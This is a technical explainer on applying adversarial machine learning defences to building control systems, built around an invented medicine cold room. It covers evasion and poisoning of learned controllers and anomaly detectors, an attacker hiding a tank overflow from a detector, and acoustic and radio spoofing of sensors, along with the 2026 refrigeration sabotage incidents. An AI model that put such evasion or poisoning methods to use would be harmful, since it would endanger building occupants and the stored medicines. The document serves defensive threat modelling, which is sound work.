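# Applying adversarial machine learning defences to safety-critical building systems

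## Building control systems, the learned models in them, and adversarial attacks

A building automation system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and software that runs a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, refrigeration and related equipment. It may also cover lifts, door locks, fire alarms and medical gas, depending on the building. It is a form of operational technology (OT), meaning computing that monitors or controls physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists building automation systems as an example of OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

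Building owners have started to add learned models to their control systems. These models get their behaviour from training on data or in simulation, while older software follows rules written by engineers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers exploit this dependence on data and how defenders can respond. Most of the field's defences come from image classification, where errors produce wrong labels rather than physical effects such as a stopped compressor, which can result from an error in a building control system.

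In this invented example, a cold room for medicines has a setpoint of 4 °C and must stay between 2 and 8 °C, while its surroundings are at 24 °C. Its thermal time constant is 10 hours, so with the refrigeration off, the temperature gap between the room and its surroundings shrinks by about 63% in that time. The controller uses a temperature sensor that spans -10 to 40 °C, a range of 50 K.

### From the sensor to the cloud

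Engineers usually describe a building automation system in layers, and the cold room has components in each. The field layer holds the sensors and actuators. According to *The Security of Smart Buildings* (Ciholas, Lennie and colleagues, 2019), a thermometer at this level often sends only a varying voltage. The automation layer holds the local controllers, small computers that convert the voltage to degrees, compare the result with a setpoint (the temperature to hold) and switch the compressor on or off. The management layer sits above them. Its supervisory server collects and logs data from all the controllers and tunes the plant as a whole. This layer also contains the operators' screens and the archive of past readings. It often has an internet connection for remote maintenance by contractors, and cloud services use the same connection.

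Local controllers mostly keep working when the supervisory server is down, which Ciholas and colleagues count as a source of resilience. This does not protect against wrong setpoints, because a local controller accepts setpoints from the supervisory level and will hold a room at 12 °C just as accurately as at 4 °C.

The layers are also less separate than the diagram shows. Smart locks, some cameras and some smoke detectors combine a sensor and controller in one device and connect directly to a server. *Composite Vulnerabilities and Hybrid Threats for Smart Sensors and Field Busses* (2025) describes an office where a visitor's calendar invitation produces a door code. The same chain of systems then lights the corridor, heats the meeting room and, for employees, updates the payroll record.

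Devices exchange messages using protocols such as BACnet, KNX and Modbus. BACnet represents each device's data as objects with properties, which other devices can send requests to read or write. For example, the cold room's thermometer would be an object whose "present value" property holds the current temperature. On most installed networks, requests contain no proof of who sent them. As Manzella and Hastings (2026) point out in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*, any device on the network can read values, write them and issue commands.

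Building automation systems have weak security mostly for historical reasons. In *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems*, Li, Ren and colleagues explain that the original installations had no outside connections and no sockets that a stranger could easily plug into. Field devices also tend to lack the computing power for full cryptography, so adding it later is hard. KNX is known to send passwords as plain text, and Modbus over Ethernet has no cryptographic protection. *Composite Vulnerabilities and Hybrid Threats for Smart Sensors and Field Busses* covers 108 building protocols and field busses, of which 19 have security by design and 11 offer it as an option. BACnet has a secure variant, BACnet Secure Connect, but Manzella and Hastings report that owners rarely deploy it. They also cite a count of roughly 31,000 internet-connected BACnet devices in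 the United States, so it is no longer safe to assume that building systems are isolated.

A learned model's inputs are only as trustworthy as the network that carries them. An attacker on a BACnet network may be able to write a false temperature directly. Authenticating the messages would remove much of this problem without any adversarial machine learning defences. It would not help if someone warmed a sensor by hand or if an attacker already controlled a legitimate device.

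### Where the learned models sit

A model has the most direct physical effect when it chooses the setpoints. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from training, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator to maximise a score. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a competition for such controllers, sets out a typical interface. Every five minutes the controller reads inputs including each zone's temperature, the positions of dampers and reheat valves, the outside temperature, the occupancy and the time of day. For a building with K air-handling units and V zones, it then outputs K + 1 on/off commands and 3K + 2 + 2V continuous settings. Even a building with two units and 20 zones therefore needs three on/off commands and 48 continuous settings at each step.

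It is hard to say how many real buildings run this way. Goldfeder and colleagues write that broad adoption of optimised control remains elusive because controllers work only in the building they were made for. Vendors are more optimistic. R-Zero (2026), which sells energy-saving software, announced a deployment at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford. Its product is part of the control loop and adjusts heating, cooling and ventilation setpoints using live occupancy data. The company describes its healthcare market as non-clinical facilities, which limits how much concern the deployment should raise.

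Forecasting models affect equipment indirectly. They predict temperature or energy load, and a planning controller uses the predictions to compare possible actions. According to *ThermoForce* (2026), general-purpose forecasting models can now make competitive predictions with little or no data from the building.

An anomaly detector is a model of normal operation that raises an alarm when readings or network traffic depart from it. Manzella and Hastings trained five detectors on traffic from a simulated small commercial building and then ran six kinds of attack. They scored the results by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines recall (the share of real attacks that a detector catches) with the share of alarms that are genuine. The best detector averaged 0.864. It scored above 0.99 on message floods and network scanning, but scores for tampering and false sensor data were only around 0.77.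 These lower scores matter because a false reading is what would spoil the medicines, and it can arrive as an ordinary-looking message.

Fault diagnosis used to end with a report to a technician, but some products now act on the faults they find. Noda says its software finds faults, fixes them and verifies the result without human intervention, and that it has 1,200 buildings in its portfolio (Russo, 2026, *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*). Learned models also process camera images to count people and check faces at doors. The newest additions are assistants that accept spoken or written requests, and agents that act on their own plans. Honeywell's Forge Cognition, described in Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), uses AI agents to simulate operating scenarios and coordinate actions across a building's existing systems.

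These products don't fit well with official advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business network, where they might work on exported data. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. An agent that repairs faults unattended goes against both recommendations.

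### Safety functions, and how a model can still reach them

A safety function, such as smoke control or a heater cut-out, is one whose failure can injure people or destroy what the building protects. Safety functions usually rely on conventional controls, such as a fire panel with fixed logic or a thermostat that opens a circuit at a set temperature. CISA and its partners single out language models, writing that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

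A learned model can affect a safety function even when it is not part of one. In many buildings, the smoke-control system uses the ordinary ventilation fans and dampers, so a learned controller that keeps sending commands to a damper after the fire panel has taken it over interferes with smoke control. BACnet ranks commands by priority to settle such conflicts, which works if the installer set the priorities up properly. Li and colleagues make the broader point that linking fire alarms and access control to the rest of the system saves money but removes the physical isolation that used to protect them.

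Learned models can also affect safety through the people who use them. CISA warns that operators who rely on an AI system can miss safety information that the system misses, and false alarms distract them from real ones. A misled controller can also increase how often backup protection is needed. Suppose a cold room has a separate high-temperature alarm with its own sensor, and the alarm fails once in a hundred times. That failure rate is tolerable if the room overheats once a decade, but much less so if a misled controller overheats it every month.

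### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a deployed model's inputs to make its output wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train or retrain the model. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes how poisoning can work in industrial plants. Operators often retrain their anomaly detectors on recent operating data because the signals drift over the months. If an attacker feeds in a corrupted sensor's signals during the retraining period, the detector can learn to classify them as normal and later raise no alarm during the real attack. The cold room's detector would be vulnerable to the same attack if it were retrained on the previous month's sensor readings.

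The evasion problem has a compact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the true input, δ is the attacker's change to it, θ is the model's parameters and y is the correct output. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The condition under "max" limits the change in any single input to ε, the perturbation budget, which for building sensors is conveniently stated as a fraction of each input's range. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The original work concerned classifiers, but the formula does not depend on that, and *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) uses the same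 idea for models that output quantities. A controller has no correct label, so its loss can be any quantity the attacker wants to increase, for instance the distance between the room's temperature and 4 °C some hours later.

For the cold room's sensor, ε = 0.01 means half a degree. Suppose the controller holds the reading at exactly 4 °C. If the attacker makes the sensor read 4 K too low, the room settles at 8 °C, the top of the permitted range. This requires a budget of 4/50 = 0.08. Making the sensor read 2 K too high cools the room to 2 °C and requires a budget of only 0.04.

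An ordinary thermostat would fail in the same way. Robust training alone cannot fix this if the sensor is the only source of information, because the true temperature is missing from the input. A learned controller adds a different weakness. It may have dozens of inputs, and small coordinated changes to many of them may produce an output that no engineer would have written into a rule.

The usual way to search for such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at the true input, or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input would raise the loss. It moves every input a small step in that direction, brings any input more than ε from its true value back within that limit (the projection), and repeats until the loss stops growing. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is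 equivalent to lowering its negative.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that a model able to withstand PGD will also withstand other attacks that rely on gradients. This is decent evidence for handwritten digits and small photographs. It is not known whether the conclusion holds for a controller coupled to a building, so a tester should not assume that it does.

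PGD needs the model's gradients, so it suits a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters. A black-box attacker does not know them, but can estimate the gradients by sending inputs and comparing the outputs, or can build a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the original. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Against a live controller that acts every five minutes, 1,000 queries would take about three and a half days, and each one might visibly move equipment. This gives some protection, unless the attacker can buy the same product and experiment on a bench.

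An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. NIST reports that two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that another group later circumvented 13 published defences. Tests that use only standard attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than this literature suggests. According to NIST, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. Attackers who have broken into real building systems did not need gradients either. A defence for a building should stop frozen or constant readings as well as optimised ones.

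### The families of defence

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. Certification shows, by proof or by a statistical argument at a stated confidence, that the model's output will not change if the input changes by less than a given amount, called the certified radius. Detection raises an alarm when inputs or behaviour depart from normal. Data protection controls who can write to the training data and screens out suspicious records before retraining. Limits outside the model restrict what a wrong output can do, whatever caused it. The strongest kind is an independent limit, a protective device with its own sensor and wiring that no learned model can override.

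NIST notes that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and that certification by formal proof scales badly to large models. These defences may also give only partial protection, even for image classifiers, for which they were mainly developed. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small photographs classified 46% of them correctly under their strongest white-box attacks.

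The simulator that Goldfeder and colleagues use already includes a mild version of an outside limit. Whatever the controller outputs, the simulator keeps every damper at least 10% open and caps recirculated air at 70%, so no controller can save energy by cutting off the fresh air. In a real building, though, a rule like this would not count as an independent limit, because it is software on the same computer as the controller.

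### How a building differs from an image classifier

Building control differs from image classification in three ways that affect how useful these defences are. Its inputs are correlated time series, its outputs affect later inputs, and some of its errors have worse physical consequences than others.

Correlation over time mostly helps the defender. A cold room with a 10-hour time constant does not warm by 3 K in a minute, so a reading that jumps that far is suspect on physical grounds alone. To stay hidden, an attacker has to produce a believable history of readings that agrees with the other sensors. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, write that size limits such as ε do not have the same significance for attacks on networks and control systems as for images. They would describe such an attacker by asking which channels the attacker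 can alter, how well the attacker understands the physical process, who chooses the moment of attack, and whether a person is watching the screen.

Zizzo and colleagues tested this on recorded data from a water-treatment testbed. The detector used a neural network to predict the flow into a tank and the water level, and raised an alarm when the accumulated prediction error crossed a threshold. The simulated attacker could falsify only the actuator signals (the states of valves and pumps) sent to the detector. By choosing these signals over the whole attack rather than one step at a time, the attacker kept the accumulated error below the threshold for both sensors while the tank overflowed. The researchers found that knowing how the process evolves was crucial to hiding the attack. Because the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and the experiment included no human operator, the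 result shows that such an attack is possible but says little about how likely it is to succeed in practice.

Control systems involve feedback, unlike image classification, where labelling one photograph does not affect the next. In the cold room, a false low reading keeps the compressor off, so the room warms and the next true temperature is higher. If the attacker's budget is fixed, the reading then rises too, and a sound controller starts cooling again, which is why the room in the earlier calculation settled at 8 °C. A controller that responds wrongly to some readings might not recover, and heat from small errors in the same direction would then build up in the room.

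Feedback also makes stored data a poor test of robustness. *ThermoForce* makes the related point that setting the heating or cooling is an intervention, so a model that forecasts a building well under its usual operation can still be wrong about the effect of an unusual command. Stored data has a similar limitation in a robustness test, because recorded readings don't change when the controller makes a mistake. The test has to simulate hours of interaction between the attack, the controller and the room.

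An image benchmark generally counts each wrong label as one error, but in the cold room the harm from an error depends on the temperature. A 1 K error is harmless at 4 °C and may ruin the whole stock at 7.5 °C. The cold limit is closer to the setpoint than the warm one, and freezing ruins many vaccines outright. Goldfeder and colleagues build some of this into their competition score, where the comfort penalty grows linearly until a zone is 5 K outside its comfort band and quadratically after that. That shape suits offices, where people get gradually more uncomfortable. In a medicine store, the harm rises almost as a step at each end of the temperature range, and the loss in the evasion formula should do the same. Otherwise the search for a worst case will favour large errors in the middle of the range over the half-degree error that spoils the stock.

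## Deciding what an attacker could do and what harm would follow

Before choosing among defences, the cold room's owner needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can read and can change. A controller that tolerates a half-degree error in its readings is little help if the likely attacker can rewrite the setpoint. Starting from the harm and working back to the attacker makes sense because there are far fewer ways for a building to hurt people than there are devices in it.

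### Working back from the harm

The owner begins by listing the safety functions. The cold room has to keep the medicines between 2 °C and 8 °C, and an alarm has to reach someone when it fails to. Refrigeration coils collect ice, so controllers regularly stop the cooling and melt it, often with an electric heater. If the cold room has such a heater, its cut-out is a safety function too. With the refrigeration off, the room can't get warmer than its surroundings at 24 °C, but a heater stuck on could make it hotter and might set it on fire.

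For each safety function, the owner lists the learned models that can affect it, directly or indirectly. A learned controller that picks the setpoint affects both temperature limits. A forecasting model that moves defrosts to hours of cheap electricity affects the heater. An anomaly detector doesn't control any equipment, but it belongs on the list if staff take the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. A model that only drafts the monthly energy report can be left off. If no learned model can affect a safety function, adversarial machine learning defences won't help protect it, and the owner has to rely on ordinary security and good engineering.

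For each remaining pair, the owner then states what access the attacker would need. "Access to the network" is too vague, because any device on an ordinary BACnet network can write values, whereas a contractor's login to a cloud dashboard may allow only reading. The owner should specify which messages the attacker can change and for how long, and whether the attacker knows the model's parameters or could buy the same product and study it.

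You can settle most cases by asking whether the same access allows a simpler attack. Someone who can falsify 30 inputs to a learned controller over an unprotected network can usually also switch off the compressor, so they don't need a gradient-based attack. The table below applies this test to the cold room.

| Access the attacker has | Simplest way to spoil the stock | What attacking a learned model would add |
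|---|---|---|
| Can write settings on the local controller | Raise the setpoint or start a long defrost | Nothing, unless a separate detector would raise an alarm |
| Can falsify sensor messages but cannot write settings | Report a constant false temperature | A way past checks that reject constant or implausible values |
| Can get close to the sensor but not onto the network | Warm or chill the sensor | A bigger effect from a small disturbance, if the controller overreacts |
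| Can alter the stored readings used for retraining | None that works at once | The whole attack, because the harm comes through the retrained model |

For the case in the first row, the owner should spend money on passwords, network separation and limits on settings. Robust models might reduce the threat in the other rows, and the last step is to express that threat in the unit that measures the harm, such as degrees or pascals.

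### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

During the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration controllers in French food shops and made the cabinets heat their contents. *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026) reports that they did this by changing the defrost settings. At one supermarket in Gradignan, in south-west France, they reportedly extended a defrost cycle to eight hours and raised the temperature to about 50 °C (DomainTools Investigations, *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage*, 2026). Le Monde described a shop near Bordeaux where they changed freezer settings from −22 °C to 150 °C. A technician there saw several settings change every second, which Infosecurity Magazine took as a sign of automation.

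On 12 October, the French government's computer emergency response team identified the affected products as Danfoss's AK-SC and AK-SM controllers and the xweb controllers that Copeland sells under its own name and its Dixell brand. These controllers supervise a shop's refrigeration and let technicians adjust it remotely. They are online partly for safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine, European law requires food shops to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal warming.

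Early reports counted 250 to 350 affected French supermarkets (Playtech, *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii*, 2026). The later official figure is about 700 sites, including butchers and a slaughterhouse, and *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the French authorities counted at least 15 fires. France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so the attackers reached a number of sites equal to roughly 7% of that total in one night. The losses are less certain. *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports losses of "tens of millions of euros" for the Intermarché chain alone, while *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* (The Straits Times) cites one shop owner's estimate of a similar amount for the whole country.

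A second wave on 1 and 2 November hit more than 100 establishments, according to The Straits Times. Reports differ on how many countries it reached. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) first listed nine, Martin counted at least 11, and Infosecurity Magazine's later article *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* reported at least 12.

A count of affected stores also overstates how many lost stock. The Swedish chain ICA said the incident affected 23 of its stores and that eight had to throw food away, according to TechCentral.ie. All 23 had connected their refrigeration outside the chain's centrally managed network.

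The French blood service came closest to serious harm. Attackers reached cold rooms at three of its sites through Coolworld, a refrigeration supplier, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports a resulting temperature of 110 °C. That is almost certainly the setting rather than the air temperature, because the blood survived. DomainTools credits independent monitoring with saving it, and staff moved some of it to other cold storage. This incident is the most like an attack on the medicine cold room, and the measurement that helped did not depend on the hijacked controller.

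Something similar may have happened in the United States first. In August, refrigeration failed at at least six shops on military bases, and Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) notes that the units had gone into defrost. Reuters reported in October that the Defense Department treated the failures as suspected hacking. But by 9 November the Pentagon had not publicly called them a cyberattack, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

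### The warnings, and what nobody has established

Official warnings came quickly after the second wave. On 3 November, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review all remotely accessible refrigeration equipment, from any manufacturer, and to check defrost schedules and alarm settings for unauthorised changes. The European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement the next day, and five US agencies, including CISA, published a fact sheet on 5 November. MeriTalk covers all three.

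Most of the American advice is ordinary security: taking controllers off the internet, changing default passwords, and separating controllers from business networks. The one item specific to refrigeration is that the agencies want operators to set reasonable limits on setpoints for the devices below the controller, and alerts for any deviation (Help Net Security, *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems*, 2026). Such a limit would have rejected a setting of 150 °C regardless of the attacker's route, provided the attacker could not also change the limit.

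Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations, sent its own alert to members. Its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, recommended hard-wired mechanical cut-offs and independent thermal alarms as well as network measures, according to KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026).

By 5 November the number of internet-exposed controllers of the affected Danfoss and Copeland types had fallen by 53%, according to the scanning company Censys. Either the advice or fear may have prompted the drop.

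How the attackers got in is still partly unknown. The security company Claroty had published flaws in both makers' controllers in August, and after the first wave nobody could say whether the attackers had used them. TechCentral.ie reports that Copeland later linked the November attacks on its xweb controllers to flaws already made public. DomainTools Investigations instead blames default passwords and configurations, and calls the method "trivial". Different shops may well have had different weaknesses.

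Responsibility for the attacks is also disputed. On 9 November the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its investigators pointed to servers that had also been used to scout other industrial equipment, traces of Farsi, and a propaganda channel that publicised the attack on 13 October. The Tribune's *Unable to manage fridges* reports that Iran's foreign minister rejected the accusation. Two pro-Russian groups had already claimed the attacks, but their video contained only information that was already public. The French findings cover only the October wave. Later press reports link both waves to Iran, but no government has published comparable evidence for the November wave.

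The answer matters to a building owner mainly because it indicates what the attacker can afford. A bored amateur will probably give up when the default password stops working. A military unit can pay for something better, so the threat model should allow for a more sophisticated attack than the last one.

In every published account up to late November 2026, the attackers changed settings directly rather than fooling a learned model. The controllers carried out the commands they received, and DomainTools points out that this makes detection hard, since a hostile change to a defrost schedule can look exactly like maintenance. To distinguish the two, an anomaly detector would need data on who sent the commands and whether maintenance was scheduled at that time, as well as the commands themselves.

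### False measurements in Lviv

An earlier attack on heating is closer to the evasion problem because false measurements caused part of the harm. In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost their heating for almost two days in sub-zero weather. Dragos (2024), an industrial security company, analysed the malware in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*. FrostyGoop sends commands over Modbus, a protocol that does not authenticate the sender. The attackers used these commands to alter values in the district heating company's controllers, which then worked from inaccurate measurements and pumped cold water to the flats. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring, so the operators could not see what was happening.

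The Lviv attack didn't involve a learned model either, and it exploited the same weakness as the thermostat's on a larger scale. It does show that real attackers have caused physical harm by falsifying measurements, but not that they needed to keep the falsification small. They could write to the controllers, had cut off the operators' view of the system, and may have been inside the network for nine months, since Dragos traces the likely entry to a router in April 2023.

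### Whether attackers need adversarial examples

The best-known case against worrying about optimised attacks is *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). They drew on industry experience, including the phishing-page study that NIST cites, and found attackers getting past deployed models with simple tricks and guesswork. They concluded that researchers should model the whole system around the machine learning and account for the resources each attack requires, because an attacker picks the least demanding one that works.

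Attackers have so far used simple methods against building systems. CISA has found Iran-linked groups scanning for exposed devices and trying default passwords, according to CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time*. Easy methods are also likely to keep working. Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login* reports that Carlo Meijer of the consultancy Midnight Blue needed less than an hour with Danfoss's firmware to find six flaws that let an attacker take over a controller without logging in. While that remains possible, an attacker has no good reason to spend time computing gradients against a refrigeration system.

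Still, the record of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only the attacks that people noticed. Even the American defrosts, which visibly ruined food, had no confirmed cause more than two months later, and people could easily mistake a subtle attack on a learned controller for a worn compressor. Also, few of the buildings that attackers reached probably had a learned controller worth attacking.

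AI is also changing how much effort attacks take. Incident responders told NPR that they were seeing a massive rise in attacks carried out at least partly by AI agents, and that AI helps attackers understand equipment they have never worked with. An agent that can read a manual can also write the code for projected gradient descent. But the same agents make password guessing and bug hunting easier, so the simple attack may well remain the easiest. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore seem right about what to fix first. Their argument is less convincing as a reason never to test the model, because there are at least three situations in which an attacker might have to attack the model itself.

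An attacker may have access to sensors but not to controllers. A building might authenticate every command and still take its temperatures from cheap wireless sensors, or its weather forecast from an outside service. Against a plain thermostat, the attacker's best move is a constant false reading, which requires no optimisation. Optimisation starts to matter when something limits how false the reading can be, such as a second sensor that has to agree roughly with the first. The attacker then looks for the small, believable error that does the most damage. The number of sensors an attacker can falsify at once matters as much as the size of the error.

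Another is a need for concealment. The supermarket attackers seem to have wanted attention, and spoiled food gave it to them. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) reports that they disabled automated alerts, but they can't have done so everywhere, because Help Net Security found that some managers received alerts and saved part of their stock. An attacker who wanted to hurt patients would have reason to hide the damage. If the cold room freezes for an hour and thaws again while its log shows a steady 4 °C, a pharmacist may hand out ruined vaccines. The US agencies were warning of this kind of harm when they said people could consume unsafely stored products.

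Even so, an attacker doesn't always need adversarial machine learning to hide an attack, because one who takes over a controller can make it report anything. The flaws Claroty reported would have let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system went on reporting normal temperatures, according to Food & Drink Business. CISA has also reported attackers altering the data on operators' screens at American plants, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. Prabhu Ramachandran, whose company Facilio sells building software, said in Khaleej Times' *Could a French supermarket-type cyberattack happen in the UAE?* (2026) that the controller that carried out the commands was also the one reporting whether the equipment worked.

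An anomaly detector fed by separate sensors makes the attacker's task harder. To stay hidden, the attacker must produce readings that the detector accepts, as Zizzo and colleagues' simulated attacker did at the water-treatment testbed. Because installing a detector gives attackers a reason to use adversarial attacks, the need for them arises partly from good defence. An owner who is about to buy a detector should therefore include attacks on it in the threat model from the start, even though nobody has yet had a reason to try one on that building.

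### Interfering with the sensor itself

In the remaining situation, the attacker interferes with the sensor physically and never touches the network. A sensor measures a physical quantity and converts it to a voltage, and an outsider can disturb either stage. Authenticating the messages does not protect against this, just as it does not when someone warms a sensor by hand.

In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on the voltage signal from temperature sensors. This signal is weak, so the circuit amplifies it. When strong radio waves of the right frequency reach the amplifier, it converts part of them into a steady voltage, an effect called rectification. The controller reads this extra voltage as a change in temperature. By tuning the radio signal, the researchers could push the reading up or down. From a distance, they made an infant incubator heat or cool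 wrongly without setting off its temperature alarms. The usual protections against interference were not sufficient, so the team designed a cheap detector for corrupted signals.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Barua, Achamyeleh and Al Faruque, 2022) describes an attack on the pressure sensors of isolation rooms in hospitals and laboratories. These rooms keep their pressure slightly below that of the corridor, so that air leaks in and germs stay inside. A sensor measures the difference, and the building automation system adjusts the airflow to maintain it. Many such sensors have a resonant frequency within the range of human hearing. Sound at that frequency makes the sensing element vibrate strongly and the reading overshoot. The researchers hid tones of that frequency in ordinary music. They tested eight sensors from five manufacturers, and six resonated. The music could cause a control system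 to turn a room's negative pressure positive and push contaminated air outwards.

The team produced a change of 2.5 Pa from about 7 cm away, or from about 2.5 cm when the sensor had the usual metre-long sampling tube. American guidance sets a minimum of 2.5 Pa of negative pressure for such rooms, so the effect could cancel the whole margin of a room that only just complies. To do this, an attacker has to get a loudspeaker that close to the sensor or the end of its tube. A visitor or a cleaner could manage it, as could a planted phone, but it would not suit a unit attacking 700 sites in one night.

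Both teams fooled conventional control loops, so we can't tell from either experiment how a learned controller would fare. The experiments matter for the threat model because they describe an attacker with limited control over the sensor reading. An attacker on the network can usually report any number, but one with a radio transmitter outside the cold room can shift the reading only as far as the transmitter's power, the distance and the circuit allow. For the attacker with the transmitter, a perturbation budget describes a physical limit that an engineer can measure.

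### Converting the budget into degrees

The cold room's sensor has a span of 50 K, so a budget of ε lets an attacker offset the reading by up to 50ε kelvins. If the plant has enough capacity to follow the reading, the true temperature at the full offset settles at 4 + 50ε °C when the reading is too low and at 4 − 50ε °C when it is too high.

| Budget ε | Largest false offset | True temperature if the reading is too high | True temperature if the reading is too low |
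|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 K | 3.5 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 0.03 | 1.5 K | 2.5 °C | 5.5 °C |
| 0.04 | 2 K | 2 °C, the lower limit | 6 °C |
| 0.08 | 4 K | 0 °C | 8 °C, the upper limit |

The attacker chooses the direction, so the tolerable budget is the smaller of the two that reach a limit:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{tol}} = \frac{\min(8-4,\; 4-2)}{50} = 0.04$$

An owner who considered only warming would have set the tolerable budget at 0.08, twice the correct value. The formula also shows that raising the setpoint to 5 °C would put both limits 3 K away and increase the budget to 0.06, without changing any model. However, this would leave 1 K less margin if the compressor broke down, which is a more familiar cause of lost medicine than an attack.

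Even 0.04 is optimistic, because it assumes a constant temperature. A real compressor switches on and off, so the room's temperature varies. If it swings half a degree either side of its average, the coldest moments reach 2 °C at a budget of only 0.03. An accidental calibration error in the sensor can reduce the margin in the same way.

The conversion also assumes that the controller responds sensibly to any reading, which a learned controller may not do. It therefore gives the harm that would result if a good thermostat received the same false reading, which is a useful baseline for testing the learned controller.

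Budgets copied from image research have no physical basis here. For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031, and many later studies kept that figure. The same fraction is 1.6 K on the cold room's sensor, which seems plausible only by coincidence, and would be 0.3 K on a sensor spanning 0 to 10 °C. A threat model should therefore give the offset in kelvins and include ε for the people who train the model.

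The analysis should also identify attacks that are not limited by a perturbation budget. At one Estonian shop, attackers changed the cold room's setpoint to 50 °C. This has the same effect on an ordinary thermostat as a reading that is 46 K too low, or ε = 0.92. No offset within the sensor's range could match the effect of a 150 °C setpoint. A controller proved safe up to ε = 0.04 would not have protected the supermarkets.

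The cold room's owner has two threat statements. The first describes an attacker who can change settings, wants to destroy the stock and needs no knowledge of any model. Ordinary security and an independent limit defend against this attacker. The second describes an attacker who has no network access but has studied the same product on a bench, wants the medicines to freeze unnoticed, and can shift one temperature reading by up to 1.5 K for a whole night. By the thermostat arithmetic, this attacker can bring the room to 2.5 °C, half a degree above the point where harm begins. The 1.5 K is an assumption until an engineer tests the actual sensor with a transmitter, from as close as a stranger could get, and measures how far the reading moves.

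## Working out how much time there is to detect and respond

Once the owner knows how far an attacker could push the cold room's temperature, the next step is to work out how quickly. Two periods limit the time available to detect and respond. The control cycle is the interval at which a controller reads its inputs and sets its outputs, and any defence that runs between those steps has to finish computing within that cycle. The time to harm runs from the start of an attack until the room passes a physical limit, and detection and response both have to fit inside it. A defence can meet one deadline and miss the other. For example, a detector may need only a millisecond of computing but an hour of readings before it can detect a problem.

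### Control cycles in buildings

Learned controllers mostly work at the slow, supervisory level. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one, BCOOLER, that ran the chillers at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. It chose new settings every five minutes and had one minute for each decision. The cloud system that Google DeepMind (2018) built for Google's data centres reads its sensors every five minutes, as do the controllers in Goldfeder and colleagues' competition.

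The controllers below that level can be far faster. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical update interval of 1 to 50 ms for industrial controllers and a response time of often under 1 ms for field devices. In each scan, an industrial controller copies its inputs into memory, runs its program on the copies and then sets its outputs, so every check a defender adds makes the scan longer.

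Laws or codes set deadlines for fire alarms. NFPA Journal (2022) reports that NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, requires a sprinkler's flow sensor to signal within 90 seconds of water starting to flow. California's 2025 amendments, which Corada reproduces, let a system take up to 30 seconds to verify a smoke detector's alarm but allow no added delay for other alarm devices. A learned model that screened out false smoke alarms would have to finish within those 30 seconds, and there would be no time to screen alarms from manual call points.

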